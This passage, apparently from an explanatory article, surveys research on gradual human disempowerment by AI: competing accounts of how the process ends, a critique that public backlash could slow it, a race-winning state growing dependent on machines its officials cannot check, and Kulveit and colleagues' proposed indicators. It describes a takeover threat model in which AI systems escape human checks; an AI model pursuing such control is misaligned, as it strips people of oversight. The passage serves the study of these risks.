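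Researchers disagree about how such a process would end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require a final event, since people could simply reach a point where they could no longer reverse the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind and notes that both assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because unemployed people can still vote, strike or sabotage data centres in the early stages, and a serious backlash could slow the technology down. The backlash would have to come while governments still depended on human soldiers and taxpayers.

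A country that won a race for AI could go through the same process. Its government might dominate every foreign rival while relying more each year on machines its own officials couldn't check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for this by measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.
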